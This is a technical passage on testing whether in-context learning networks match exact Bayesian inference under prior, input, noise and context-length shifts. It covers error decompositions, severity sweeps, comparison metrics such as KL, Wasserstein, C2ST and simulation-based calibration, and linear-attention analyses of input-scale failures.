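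The network that multiplies by 0.9 also beats exact Bayes for its own training prior, with an error of 0.3025 against 0.56. It wins because it shrinks too little, which happens to reduce the error under this shift, not because it is better at inference. Under a narrower test prior, $N(0,0.25)$, the ranking reverses, with errors of 0.145 for the 0.7 network, 0.17 for exact Bayes under the training prior and 0.205 for the 0.9 network. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) report that real transformers can beat exact Bayes in the same way, and attribute this to the transformers' failure to fit the Bayesian solution.

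In-distribution loss does put some limit on the shifted error, but a loose one. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, prove that the shifted error is at most

$$4R\sqrt{(\chi^2+1)\,\mathcal{E}}+2B.$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the amount by which the network's in-distribution error exceeds that of exact Bayes, $B$ is the error under the shift of exact Bayes using the training prior, and $R$ is a bound on the true function's values. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how much more probability the test prior gives to some tasks than the training prior does.

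Cutting both Gaussian priors off at ±8 makes the theorem apply to the example and barely changes the errors. Without the cut-off, even doubling the prior's variance makes $\chi^2$ infinite. With it, $\chi^2$ is about 7,900 and the excess is 0.0125 for both networks, so the first term alone is over 300. Getting that term down to 0.1 would require an in-distribution excess of about one billionth. The theorem is useful for showing that a large enough network with enough training data eventually behaves like exact Bayes under its training prior, but we can conclude very little from it about a particular network with a small measured error.

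### The clean split and its cross term

The squared error in distribution was the Bayes risk plus the squared distance from the posterior mean. Under a shift, that still holds if the posterior mean comes from the test prior. Write $m_{\text{test}}$ and $m_{\text{train}}$ for the posterior means under the two priors, and average over the test process:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\theta-f)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test}}(\theta\mid D)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(f-m_{\text{test}})^2\big].$$

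The derivation is the same as before. In the example, the first term is 0.20. The second is 0.36 for exact Bayes under the training prior, 0.1025 for the 0.9 network and 0.8225 for the 0.7 network. Adding the two terms gives the totals in the table. *Mutual Information, Relative Entropy and Estimation Error in Semi-martingale Channels* (2017) calls the extra error from using the wrong prior, here 0.36, the penalty of mismatch. For log loss, Hülskamp and colleagues prove the corresponding result, with a KL divergence in place of the squared distance.

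If the tester measures distance from exact Bayes under the training prior instead, a third term appears:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\theta-f)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(\theta-m_{\text{train}})^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(f-m_{\text{train}})^2\big]-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(m_{\text{test}}-m_{\text{train}})(f-m_{\text{train}})\big].$$

For a given dataset, the average deviation of θ from $m_{\text{train}}$ is no longer zero, so the cross term depends on whether the network departs from $m_{\text{train}}$ toward the correct answer. In the example, $m_{\text{test}}-m_{\text{train}}$ is always 0.6. The 0.9 network departs from $m_{\text{train}}$ by $0.1\bar y$, which averages 0.3, so its error is 0.56 + 0.1025 − 0.36 = 0.3025. The 0.7 network departs by the same amount in the opposite direction, so its error is 0.56 + 0.1025 + 0.36 = 1.0225.

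Both networks are therefore equally far from exact Bayes under the training prior, both in distribution and on shifted data. That distance is a good measure of how faithfully a network reproduces its training target, but it should not be read as excess error. Measuring both fidelity and accuracy requires both distances. The cross term vanishes for every network if the two posterior means agree on every test dataset, which is true for some shifts but not others.

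### Which shifts change the correct posterior

For a regression with weights $w$, inputs $X$ and outputs $y$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(w\mid X,y)=\frac{p(w)\,p(X)\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,w)}{\int p(w')\,p(X)\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,w')\,dw'}.$$

The input distribution $p(X)$ cancels in Bayes' rule, so changing it does not change the posterior for a given dataset, whereas changing the prior $p(w)$ or the likelihood $p(y\mid x,w)$ does. This holds only if the inputs carry no information about $w$. If a simulator rescales each dataset's inputs so that the outputs have unit variance, small inputs imply large weights, and $p(X)$ no longer cancels.

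The posterior formula for linear regression shows the same thing. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (Demir and Doğan, 2025) uses a version for any Gaussian prior, in which the inverse of the prior covariance, $\Sigma_w^{-1}$, replaces $I$ and $\Sigma_w^{-1}\mu_w$ replaces $\mu_w$. The formula depends on the prior mean, the prior covariance and the noise variance, but not on the mean or covariance of the inputs. The paper subtracts the averages from $X$ and $y$ before applying it. This centring is right for a model with an unknown intercept, but the paper's model has no intercept. A reference is exact only if it makes the same assumptions as the simulator, so here the exact answer comes from the uncentred data. The difference can be large. If every input equals 1, as in the Gaussian example, centring turns them all into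 0 and the estimate falls back to the prior mean.

| Shift | Example | Does the correct posterior for a given dataset change? |
|---|---|---|
| Prior location or scale | Weights centred on 3, or three times as large | Yes |
| Prior tails | Student's t instead of Gaussian | Yes |
| Prior support | Weights in directions absent from training | Yes |
| Inputs | All inputs three times as spread out | No |
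| Query only | One distant query after an ordinary context | No |
| Noise | Variance 4 instead of 1 | Yes |
| Context length | 20 observations instead of 4 | No |
| Function class | Curves instead of straight lines | Yes, and the old model contains no true parameter |

When the prior's location or scale changes, the wrong prior skews the estimates of exact Bayes under the training prior, but this effect shrinks as data accumulate. In the example with 40 observations instead of four, its error after the shift is 0.030, compared with 0.024 for exact Bayes under the test prior and 0.025 for the sample mean. Testing whether a network uses its training prior therefore requires short contexts, where the reference estimators still give different estimates.

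Heavy tails can make squared error useless. Zhu and colleagues drew weights from Student's t distributions, whose variance is infinite or undefined at two or fewer degrees of freedom. The average of $\theta^2$ is then infinite, and so is the error of any estimator that multiplies the sample mean by a fixed $c$ other than 1, while the sample mean's own error is still 0.25. A single extreme draw could decide a comparison based on squared error. Zhu and colleagues instead measured the KL divergence between predictive distributions.

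A change of support is different because more data cannot correct for it. Goddard and colleagues trained on weight vectors of length 1 within a chosen angle of a fixed direction and tested on vectors farther round the sphere. If the training prior gives those vectors no weight, the posterior gives them none either. If the data are also noise-free, no permitted vector fits a long context and the posterior does not exist, so Goddard and colleagues used the nearest permitted vector as the reference. This reference can be very weak. With training vectors up to 45° from the fixed direction and a test vector at 175°, the nearest permitted vector is 130° away and its expected squared error is 3.3, whereas always predicting zero gives an error of 1. A network can beat this reference without having learned anything general, so Goddard and colleagues also compared their transformers with least squares.

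**Input shifts.** *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* (2026) distinguishes between changing the inputs in both context and query, in the query only, and in the context only. The correct map from data to posterior stays the same in all three cases, but the Bayes risk changes. Suppose $y=wx+\varepsilon$, with $w$ drawn from $N(0,1)$, unit noise and four examples at $x=1$. The posterior variance of $w$ is 0.2, so the Bayes risk for the function's value at a query $x=1$ is also 0.2. Tripling only the query raises it to 1.8. Tripling only the context inputs lowers it to 0.027, because larger inputs make the slope easier to estimate despite the noise. Tripling both gives 0.24.

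A network's total error includes the Bayes risk, which varies almost seventyfold across these three cases. Wakayama and Suzuki write that an input shift affects only the network's distance from exact Bayes, which is true of the part of the error the network is responsible for. The tester therefore has to subtract any rise in the Bayes risk before treating a rise in total error after a query shift as evidence against the network.

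If the noise variance was fixed in training, training did not require the network to estimate it, and changing it alters the likelihood. Raising the variance from 1 to 4 under the original prior lowers the correct multiplier for four observations from 0.8 to 0.5. The errors are then 0.50 for the correct multiplier, 0.68 for the old one and 1.00 for the sample mean, so an estimator without a prior is not always the safe choice under a shift. If the noise variance varied between training datasets, it is one of the unknown parameters, and changing its distribution is a prior shift. Liu and colleagues tested this case, and exact Bayes under the training prior inferred the new noise level as examples accumulated.

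**Context length.** Exact Bayes multiplies the sample mean by $n/(n+1)$, which rises from 0.8 for four observations to 0.95 for 20. A network trained only on contexts of four might learn the number 0.8 instead of the formula. On 20 observations from the training prior, it would then have an error of 0.072, compared with 0.048 for exact Bayes and 0.050 for the sample mean. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) proves a similar result for a transformer with a single linear attention layer. Its trained weights contain a correction that depends on the training length, and the resulting error persists even when the test context is infinitely long.

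**Function class.** If a network is trained on straight lines and tested on curves, the assumed model has no correct parameter for the test data. The posterior under that model may still exist, but no change to the prior over the line's weights can make it correct. The network can be compared against exact Bayes in a larger model that includes the curves, which bounds what any estimator could achieve. A less demanding comparison is the best straight line for the test distribution. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* shows that its single-layer network approaches that line when both the training and test contexts are long.

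### A severity sweep

The ranking of the estimators depends on the size of the shift, so a single shifted test can support almost any conclusion. Increasing one quantity in steps and computing every reference at each step avoids this problem. In the Gaussian example below, only the mean of the test prior changes.

| Mean of test prior | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayes, test prior | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
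| Exact Bayes, training prior | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 1.20 |
| Sample mean | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Network multiplying by 0.7 | 0.213 | 0.303 | 0.573 | 1.023 | 2.463 |
| Network multiplying by 0.9 | 0.213 | 0.223 | 0.253 | 0.303 | 0.463 |

Exact Bayes under the training prior has lower error than the sample mean when the test mean is 1 and higher error when it is 2. The two errors are equal at a test mean of about 1.12. For the 0.9 network this crossing is at about 1.94, and for the 0.7 network it is at about 0.65. The crossings are more informative than the error at one arbitrary test mean because they give the size of shift at which each estimator's pull towards zero stops helping.

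Such a sweep starts at the training value, to check that the network is accurate there. It moves in both directions where that makes sense, because a narrower prior can reverse the ranking that a wider one produces, and continues until the references have clearly separated. Every step reuses the same random draws, for example by adding the new prior mean to a fixed set of standard Gaussian draws, so that differences between steps come from the shift and not from sampling. It is best to test each shift alone before combining them.

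*Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models* (2023) is a good example to follow for most of this. It drew the regression weights for training from a short list of vectors, so the exact posterior mean was available. The experiments scaled the inputs by factors from 0.33 to 3, scaled the regression weights by the same factors, and separately added an offset to those weights. They also tested the exact posterior mean for the training prior under the same shifts. It was less sensitive than the transformer to input scaling but behaved similarly when the regression weights changed, so only input scaling exposed a clear fault in the transformer.

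Another advantage of using the same factors for inputs and weights is that the $y$ values are equally unfamiliar to the network in both sweeps, because tripling either one has the same effect on the outputs. The correct posterior, however, changes only when the weights are tripled.

The offset sweep is harder to compare with the others. The transformer coped with small offsets and was fairly sensitive to scaling, but the scaling shifts were larger. The weight vectors have length 4.47, so even the mildest scaling, which halved them, moved them by 2.24, while the largest offset moved them by 1. Before deciding which kind of shift does more damage, a tester should put the shifts on a common scale, such as the distance the weights move or the rise in error for exact Bayes under the training prior.

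A shift can also easily change two properties of a distribution by accident. Liu and colleagues drew the noise variance from an inverse-gamma distribution, a standard prior for variances, with both parameters equal to 20. Their small, medium and large shifts changed the parameters to 80 and 20, 100 and 400, and 100 and 1,600, which moved the typical noise level from 1 to about 0.5, 2 and 4. Raising the first parameter also narrows the distribution relative to its mean, so the relative spread fell from 24% to between 10% and 11%. Keeping the first parameter at 20 and setting the second to 5, 80 and 320 would have given nearly the same noise levels without changing the relative spread.

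## Measuring the error and reporting it

Squared error depends only on the centre of a network's posterior. A posterior can have the right centre and still be far too narrow, so testing the whole posterior requires other measures too.

### Predictive loss and distance from a reference

Predictive loss compares a prediction with the true outcome, usually by squared error for a single number and by log loss for a distribution. A tester can compute it on any data because it doesn't require the exact posterior. Log loss reflects mistakes in the stated uncertainty, which squared error does not measure.

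Both losses include the noise in the outcome, which can hide differences between networks. In *In-Context Parametric Inference*, Mittal, Bengio and colleagues (2025) trained eleven kinds of network to estimate the mean of a 100-dimensional Gaussian from 64 to 128 observations. Ten had losses between 101.28 and 101.42. Noise accounts for about 100 of each loss, so it is hard to tell from the losses how much the networks differ.

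The distance between the network's predictions and a reference estimator's predictions avoids this problem. Raventós and colleagues used the formula

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{KD}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[(f(S_k)-\hat y_k)^2\big],$$

where $f(S_k)$ is the network's prediction at position $k$ of the context, $\hat y_k$ is the reference's prediction, $K$ is the number of positions and $D$ the number of weights. The noise in the target never enters.

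The gain in precision can be large. In the earlier Gaussian example with four observations, the network that multiplies the sample mean by 0.9 instead of 0.8 has an excess loss of 0.0125. On 100 test datasets, the standard error of its loss is 0.030, which is too large to detect the excess. Subtracting the exact estimator's loss on the same datasets lowers the standard error to 0.010. The squared distance from the exact estimator also averages 0.0125, with a standard error of only 0.002. After a prior shift, the average squared distance no longer equals the excess loss, because of the cross term described earlier, unless the reference uses the test prior.

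### Expected loss and the loss of the averaged prediction

A network that returns a posterior allows two versions of squared loss. A tester can draw parameters from the posterior, score each draw's prediction and average the scores, or average the predictions first and score the result. Write $\hat y_\theta$ for the prediction made with parameter θ, $q$ for the network's posterior and $\mu_q$ for the average prediction. Then $\hat y_\theta-y$ is the sum of $\hat y_\theta-\mu_q$ and $\mu_q-y$. The first part averages to zero over $q$, so the cross term vanishes:

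$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\big[(\hat y_\theta-y)^2\big]=(\mu_q-y)^2+\mathrm{Var}_{\theta\sim q}(\hat y_\theta).$$

The expected loss is therefore the loss of the averaged prediction plus the variance of the predictions.

The 100-dimensional task confirms this. Suppose an estimator ignores the data and draws its guess from the prior, which has variance 1 in each coordinate. The guess, the true mean and the noise in the new observation each contribute 1 per coordinate, so the expected loss is 300. The average of infinitely many guesses is zero in every coordinate, which removes the guess's contribution and lowers the loss to 200. *In-Context Parametric Inference* reports 301.06 for the expected loss and 204.91 for the averaged prediction.

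The second figure is closer to 205 than to 200 mainly because the average of $S$ draws still has $1/S$ of the variance of a single draw. In the closely related experiments of *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation*, Mittal and colleagues used 25 draws per test dataset. With that many draws, the averaged guess has an expected loss of 204 and the two measures should differ by 96, which is close to the reported difference of 96.15.

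Expected squared loss is a poor measure of a posterior because it counts justified uncertainty as error. In the four-observation example, draws from the exact posterior have an expected loss of 0.40 as estimates of θ, while the posterior mean has a loss of 0.20. A network could therefore improve its score by shrinking its posterior to a point. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. On 100-dimensional linear regression, a maximum-likelihood network scored 28.1 on both expected loss and the loss of averaged predictions, while a Gaussian posterior scored 45.9 on the first and 25.5 on the second.

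The averaged prediction doesn't test the width of the posterior, and averaging can be meaningless. In a Gaussian mixture, the labels of two clusters can swap from one draw to the next, so the average may fall between the clusters. *In-Context Parametric Inference* reports only the expected loss for these mixtures.

### Comparing whole distributions

**KL divergence** comes in two directions. Write $p$ for the exact posterior and $q$ for the network's. The forward divergence averages over the exact posterior, and the reverse divergence averages over the network's:

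$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p}\Big[\log\frac{p(\theta)}{q(\theta)}\Big],\qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\|p)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\Big[\log\frac{q(\theta)}{p(\theta)}\Big].$$

Forward KL is large when the network gives too little probability to plausible values, and reverse KL is large when it gives too much to implausible ones. Suppose the exact posterior has two equal peaks ten standard deviations apart. An output that matches one peak perfectly and misses the other has a forward KL of 24.3 nats and a reverse KL of 0.69. One wide Gaussian with the correct overall mean and variance has a forward KL of 0.94 and a reverse KL of about 3.7. Since the better output depends on which direction is used, a report should give both, particularly if training minimised one of them.

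Mittal and colleagues define symmetric KL as the average of forward and reverse KL, so the larger of the two can dominate it. They report a symmetric KL of 46.8 for the prior on the 100-dimensional Gaussian task. With about 96 observations per dataset, the exact values per dimension are roughly 94 for reverse KL and 2.3 for forward KL, so the average contains almost no information about forward KL. All three measures normally require the density of the exact posterior, which limits them to tractable problems.

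**Wasserstein distance** measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The squared 2-Wasserstein distance is

$$W_2^2=\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(\theta_q,\theta_p)\sim\pi}\,\|\theta_q-\theta_p\|^2,$$

where π ranges over all ways of pairing draws from the two distributions. For one-dimensional Gaussians it equals the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Samples are enough to estimate it, and it stays finite for a point estimate. It depends on the units of the parameters, though, so one parameter on a large scale can hide errors in all the others.

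Finite samples also inflate the measured distance. Mittal and colleagues compared network samples with MCMC samples, a comparison they call a crude proxy for posterior quality. On the 100-dimensional Gaussian task, the prior scored 13.96 and several networks scored about 1.34. The paper labels these scores as squared distances, but they must be unsquared, because the prior's squared distance is about 180. Two sets of 25 draws from the exact posterior would be roughly 1.3 apart, so a score of 1.34 is compatible with no error. Reports should therefore give the distance between two runs of the reference alongside the network's score.

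**The classifier two-sample test** (C2ST) trains a classifier to tell the network's samples from reference samples and measures its accuracy on held-out samples. An accuracy of 0.5 means the classifier cannot separate them, and 1.0 means it always can. The best possible accuracy is one half plus half the total variation distance between the two distributions. For two Gaussians of equal width whose means differ by δ standard deviations, this accuracy is $\Phi(\delta/2)$, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian.

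The classifier two-sample test (C2ST) can detect errors in shape that comparing means and variances would miss, and small errors add up across dimensions. With a shift of 0.2 standard deviations in one coordinate, the best possible classifier reaches an accuracy of 0.54, but with the same shift in 100 independent coordinates it reaches 0.84. Scores near 1 don't distinguish a bad posterior estimate from a much worse one. A score near 0.5 may reflect a weak classifier rather than an accurate estimate. To rule that out, the tester can shift a set of reference samples by a known amount and check that the classifier distinguishes them from unshifted ones.

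**Interval coverage** is the share of test datasets on which a stated interval contains the true parameter. A 90% interval should contain it 90% of the time, and lower coverage indicates overconfidence. A network can have correct coverage without using the data, so the report should also give the average interval width.

The table gives these measures for five possible outputs in the Gaussian example, with four observations per dataset and θ drawn from the training prior $N(0,1)$. The losses are for estimates of θ itself.

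| Output | Expected loss | Loss of averaged prediction | Forward KL | Reverse KL | $W_2^2$ | Best C2ST accuracy | Coverage of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 90% |
| Correct mean, half the width | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 59% |
| Single point at the posterior mean | 0.20 | 0.20 | infinite | infinite | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0% |
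| The prior, unchanged | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 3.20 | 1.11 | 0.75 | 90% |
| Exact posterior for the prior $N(3,1)$ | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 62% |

Forward KL is almost the same for the posterior with half the correct width and for the unchanged prior, although the first gives the best possible point estimate and the second does not use the data. Reverse KL and the loss of the averaged prediction easily distinguish them. Coverage alone would favour the prior, because its 90% interval is more than twice as wide as the exact one.

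### When the two-sample test has the wrong reference

The last row of the table shows the exact posterior for the prior $N(3,1)$. It scores 0.75 on C2ST because the reference is the posterior for a different prior, $N(0,1)$. A tester who changes the network's prior to $N(3,1)$ but keeps the old reference would therefore give 0.75 to a network that uses the new prior perfectly and a perfect 0.5 to one that still returns the old posterior. With the same shift in two dimensions, the correct network's score rises to 0.83.

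In *Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models*, Vetter, Gloeckler and colleagues (2025) tested robustness on a two-dimensional Gaussian benchmark. They gave networks a shifted prior and scored them against the posterior for the original prior. They report that a wrong prior increased the error more than a wrong likelihood did. Part of that increase would appear even with perfect inference, because the two priors have different correct posteriors. The scores measure how far each answer is from the one the original prior would have given, which is a reasonable definition of robustness, but they cannot measure how well a network performed inference with the prior it received.

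Scoring the same outputs against the posterior for the supplied prior would show that. It also helps to run the classifier on exact samples from the two posteriors, which gives the score a perfect network would get against the original reference.

### Simulation-based calibration and its limits

Simulation-based calibration, introduced earlier as a check on MCMC samplers, also works on draws from a network's posterior. If the posterior is exact, the true θ is one more draw from it, so its rank among the network's draws is equally likely to take any value. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) recommends plotting the ranks as a histogram, which should be flat. A U shape suggests a posterior that is too narrow, and a slope suggests one that is off-centre. In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues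 (2022) point out that the check amounts to testing the coverage of intervals of every width at once.

An estimator that returns the prior unchanged can pass the rank test. The true θ and the estimator's draws all come independently from the same prior, so every rank of θ among the draws is equally likely. The errors on individual datasets are large, but they cancel across datasets. The true θ exceeds a draw from the prior 86% of the time when four observations average 1.5, 14% of the time when they average −1.5, and exactly 50% of the time over all datasets.

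Modrák and colleagues show that this weakness comes from ranking the parameters alone. They recommend also ranking a quantity that depends on the data, especially the likelihood $p(D\mid\theta)$. In the Gaussian example, the true θ has a higher likelihood than a draw from the prior about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a draw from the exact posterior, so the ranks cluster at one end of the histogram. Ranking the likelihood can also reveal that an estimator ignores only part of the data, such as the first observation.

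Ranking the likelihood doesn't make the check reliable for shifted data, because the check still averages over the training prior. Suppose a network's posterior is badly wrong whenever a dataset's four observations average more than 3. Only 0.4% of training datasets have an average that high, so a check with 1,000 simulations would contain about four of them, far too few to distort the histogram. If the prior mean moves to 3, half the datasets are affected.

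Running the check on simulations from the test prior doesn't isolate the network's approximation error either. The posterior under the test prior gives flat ranks on these simulations, so a network that accurately reproduces the posterior under its training prior will fail. For example, credible intervals from the exact posterior under a $N(0,1)$ prior cover the true θ only 62% of the time when θ is drawn from $N(3,1)$. This undercoverage is a real problem for a user, but it comes from the prior, not the network's approximation.

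In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) focus the check on one observed dataset. They draw θ from the approximate posterior for that dataset, simulate more data from θ, and compute a new posterior from the observed and simulated data together. The rank of the original draw among draws from the new posterior should again be uniform. In one of their experiments, on a model with 50 groups of five observations, the ordinary check found no fault even with many simulations, while the focused check found one. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) recommends the focused check once real data are available, because accuracy on those data often matters more than accuracy over the whole prior.

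An estimator that always returns the prior still passes this version if the tester ranks only the parameters, because it returns the same distribution for both posteriors. A network trained on one context length may also fail just because the combined dataset is longer than the original. The simulated data still come from the assumed model, and Modrák and colleagues note that calibration checks of this kind cannot detect a mismatch between the model and the process that produced the real data.

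### A reporting protocol

The network's absolute loss should appear beside that of every reference, because a reader can't interpret a ratio or a win count without those losses. *In-Context Parametric Inference* summarises its results across tasks partly by how often each method came first, which gives a lead of 0.02 the same weight as a lead of 200. Raventós and colleagues plot the transformer's loss next to those of two exact Bayes estimators, on both training tasks and new tasks, and show its distance from each estimator. A reader can then check whether the transformer is accurate and which estimator it resembles.

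Results also need a separate row or curve for each context length and each severity of shift, with the unshifted result in the same table. An average over lengths mostly reflects the short contexts, where every estimator has a high loss. In the Gaussian example with one to 16 observations, the first four lengths contribute 53% of the total Bayes risk. If a network stopped improving after the tenth observation, the average would barely change.

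The tester should train several networks from different random seeds and report each one's result or their spread. This matters more under a shift than in distribution, because networks with identical training losses, such as the earlier two that multiply the sample mean by 0.7 and 0.9, can differ widely when the prior changes.

A measured error depends on which test datasets were drawn as well as on the training seed. *In-Context Parametric Inference* uses six seeds and a fixed set of 100 test datasets, so its error bars leave out the variation from drawing those datasets. On the 100-dimensional Gaussian task, direct optimisation scores 101.24 in one table and 100.88 in another, both with a stated error of 0.00. The difference, which presumably comes from different test datasets, is larger than the spread among ten of the eleven networks. A second interval, calculated over test datasets,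 would show this uncertainty. It should treat each dataset as one unit, because queries that share a context have related errors. For comparisons between estimators, the interval should be for the difference in loss on the same datasets, which is usually much narrower than the interval for either loss alone.

Testers should not use the shifted data to choose the architecture, the learning rate or when to stop training. If a tester trained the 0.7 and 0.9 networks and kept whichever did better with the prior mean at 3, the reported error would be 0.30, although the average over the two is 0.66. Raventós and colleagues avoid this by choosing the largest learning rate at which training is stable, which requires no test data. If selection requires some shifted data, the final test should use a different shift. The same rule applies to the reference methods. Mittal and colleagues tuned their optimisation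 baseline by searching for a learning rate that worked on all the test datasets, which gave the baseline a small advantage over the networks.

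## Changed inputs: failures where the right answer stays the same

An input shift does not change the correct posterior for a given dataset, so if a network departs from that posterior after the shift, its training prior cannot explain the error. Most experiments on this question also use noise-free outputs and at least as many examples as unknown weights. The data then determine the function exactly, so the Bayes risk is zero and all of the measured error comes from the network.

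### One layer of linear attention

The mechanism is easiest to follow in a network small enough to solve by hand. This network is one attention layer without the softmax, the step that normally turns attention scores into positive weights summing to 1. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* analysed it in 2023. Given $M$ examples and a query $x_*$, the trained layer predicts

$$\hat y=x_*^\top G\Big(\frac1M\sum_i y_ix_i\Big),$$

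where $G$ is a matrix of trained weights. Least squares has the same form, except that the inverse of $\frac1M\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$ replaces $G$. The layer can compute the average of $y_ix_i$ from the context, but it has to use one fixed matrix where least squares calculates a new inverse for every dataset.

Training finds the best fixed matrix for the training inputs. With a single weight $w$ and no noise, $y_i=wx_i$, so the prediction is $GSwx_*$, where $S$ is the average of $x_i^2$. It is correct when $GS=1$, but $S$ varies between datasets. Minimising the average of $(1-GS)^2$ gives $G=\mathbb{E}[S]/\mathbb{E}[S^2]$. For Gaussian inputs with variance λ and training contexts of length $N$, this equals $1/(\lambda(1+2/N))$, which approaches $1/\lambda$ as contexts get longer. For inputs with covariance matrix Λ, the paper proves that training converges to

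$$G=\Big(\Lambda+\frac1N\Lambda+\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)}{N}I\Big)^{-1}.$$

The weights therefore contain an approximate inverse of the training covariance. If the test inputs have covariance Λ′ and the contexts are long, the prediction becomes $x_*^\top\Lambda^{-1}\Lambda'w$ instead of $x_*^\top w$. Inputs with three times the variance give predictions about three times too large. Tripling the inputs themselves multiplies their variance by nine, so the predictions are about nine times too large. Least squares gives the right answer in both cases.

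Short training contexts change these factors. With 20 weights, 40 training examples and unit variance, $G$ is the identity matrix divided by 1.525. Even with an infinitely long context from the training distribution, the predictions are only 66% of their correct size. Tripling the variance makes them about twice their correct size.

The same layer still works well under two other shifts. Its prediction is proportional to the outputs, so multiplying every $y$ by ten multiplies the prediction by ten, as it should. An unusual query also doesn't harm the prediction if the context is long and has ordinary inputs.

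### How depth changes the error

Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, extended the analysis to $L$ layers of linear attention. Each layer carries out one step of gradient descent on the context, which means that it moves the estimated weights in the direction that reduces the remaining error. After training on inputs with a fixed covariance, each step includes the stored inverse $\Lambda^{-1}$. For long, noise-free contexts, the loss on inputs with covariance Λ′ is

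$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{tr}\;\Omega'\Big[(I-\Lambda^{-1}\Lambda')^L\Big]^\top\Lambda'\,(I-\Lambda^{-1}\Lambda')^L,$$

where Ω′ is the average of $ww^\top$ over the test tasks.

In one dimension, write $r$ for the test variance divided by the training variance. Each layer multiplies the remaining error in the weight by $1-r$. On training data $r=1$, so a single layer removes the whole error. When $r=3$ each layer overshoots, and the error changes sign and doubles. With a unit weight and a training variance of 1, the loss is $(1-r)^{2L}\,r$:

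| Test variance | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicting zero | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| One layer | 0.125 | 0 | 0.375 | 2 | 12 |
| Four layers | 0.002 | 0 | 0.006 | 2 | 768 |

Adding layers helps as long as the variance less than doubles, because each layer then shrinks the error. Beyond that point, extra layers increase the error, and when the variance triples, four layers are 256 times worse than predicting zero. Testing at only one shift could therefore make deeper networks look more or less robust, depending on the size of the shift.

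The loss can rise even when the overall scale of the inputs stays the same. Suppose the training inputs have variance 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and the test inputs have these variances swapped. Then $r$ is 10 in the second direction. With unit weights, the loss is about 81 for one layer and 43 million for four, compared with 1.1 for always predicting zero. Bordelon and colleagues gradually rotated the input covariance in their experiments, and the loss rose with the rotation at every depth they tried.

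### Full transformers on shifted inputs

Ordinary transformers also contain softmax attention, normalisation and feedforward layers, so these formulas can guide the choice of tests but don't predict the results. Part of the pattern does carry over, since *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* notes that the transformers of Garg and colleagues had also failed in 2022 when the inputs changed scale. They correctly predicted zero for a query orthogonal to every input in the context. The context contains no information about the weights in such a direction, so the posterior mean of those weights is still the prior mean of zero.

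The same paper also trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on 20-dimensional regression, always with unit-variance inputs. They still worked when each dataset had a new random covariance, provided the average variance stayed at 1, but failed when it rose to 4 or 9. The nonlinear network is therefore more robust than one linear layer, but only over a limited range. The error also spiked when the test context was longer than any in training, which the paper tentatively attributes to untrained position encodings. A test of input scale should therefore use only context lengths seen in training.

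Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, changed the direction of the inputs instead of their size. They trained a transformer on contexts of 40 examples whose inputs all lay in a random 10-dimensional subspace of a 20-dimensional space. It was accurate on new inputs from that subspace but failed badly on inputs from the orthogonal subspace, where least squares works equally well. On inputs that blended the two subspaces, they also computed the errors of an estimator that ignores the unfamiliar components and runs least squares on the rest. These errors did not match the transformer's, which suggests that the transformer was not simply ignoring those components.

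This failure is weak evidence about the method the network uses on familiar inputs. A transformer first multiplies each input by a weight matrix, and the gradient for that matrix is zero in any direction absent from the training data. Outputs, padded with zeros, pass through the same matrix and can add at most one direction. The first-layer weights therefore received no training signal in at least nine of the ten new directions, and the network would have failed even with a perfect regression algorithm in its later layers.

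In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) ran two tests that avoid this objection. In the simpler one, they trained a transformer on straight lines with inputs between 0 and 1, then tested it on inputs between −1 and 0. The test inputs were no larger in magnitude than the training inputs and passed through the same trained weights, but the error rose sharply as soon as they left the training interval.

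Their second test used ten-dimensional inputs and random nonlinear functions. Each function was a small neural network with 100 ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The networks had no bias terms, so tripling the input exactly triples the output. A context with tripled inputs therefore gives the same information about the function as the original, and exact Bayes would have the same normalised error at every input scale. The transformer's normalised error rose from 0.23 to 0.77 when the input range tripled, where always predicting zero would score 1. Exact Bayes would also make errors, because 100 examples do not determine such a function, but the entire increase comes from the transformer.

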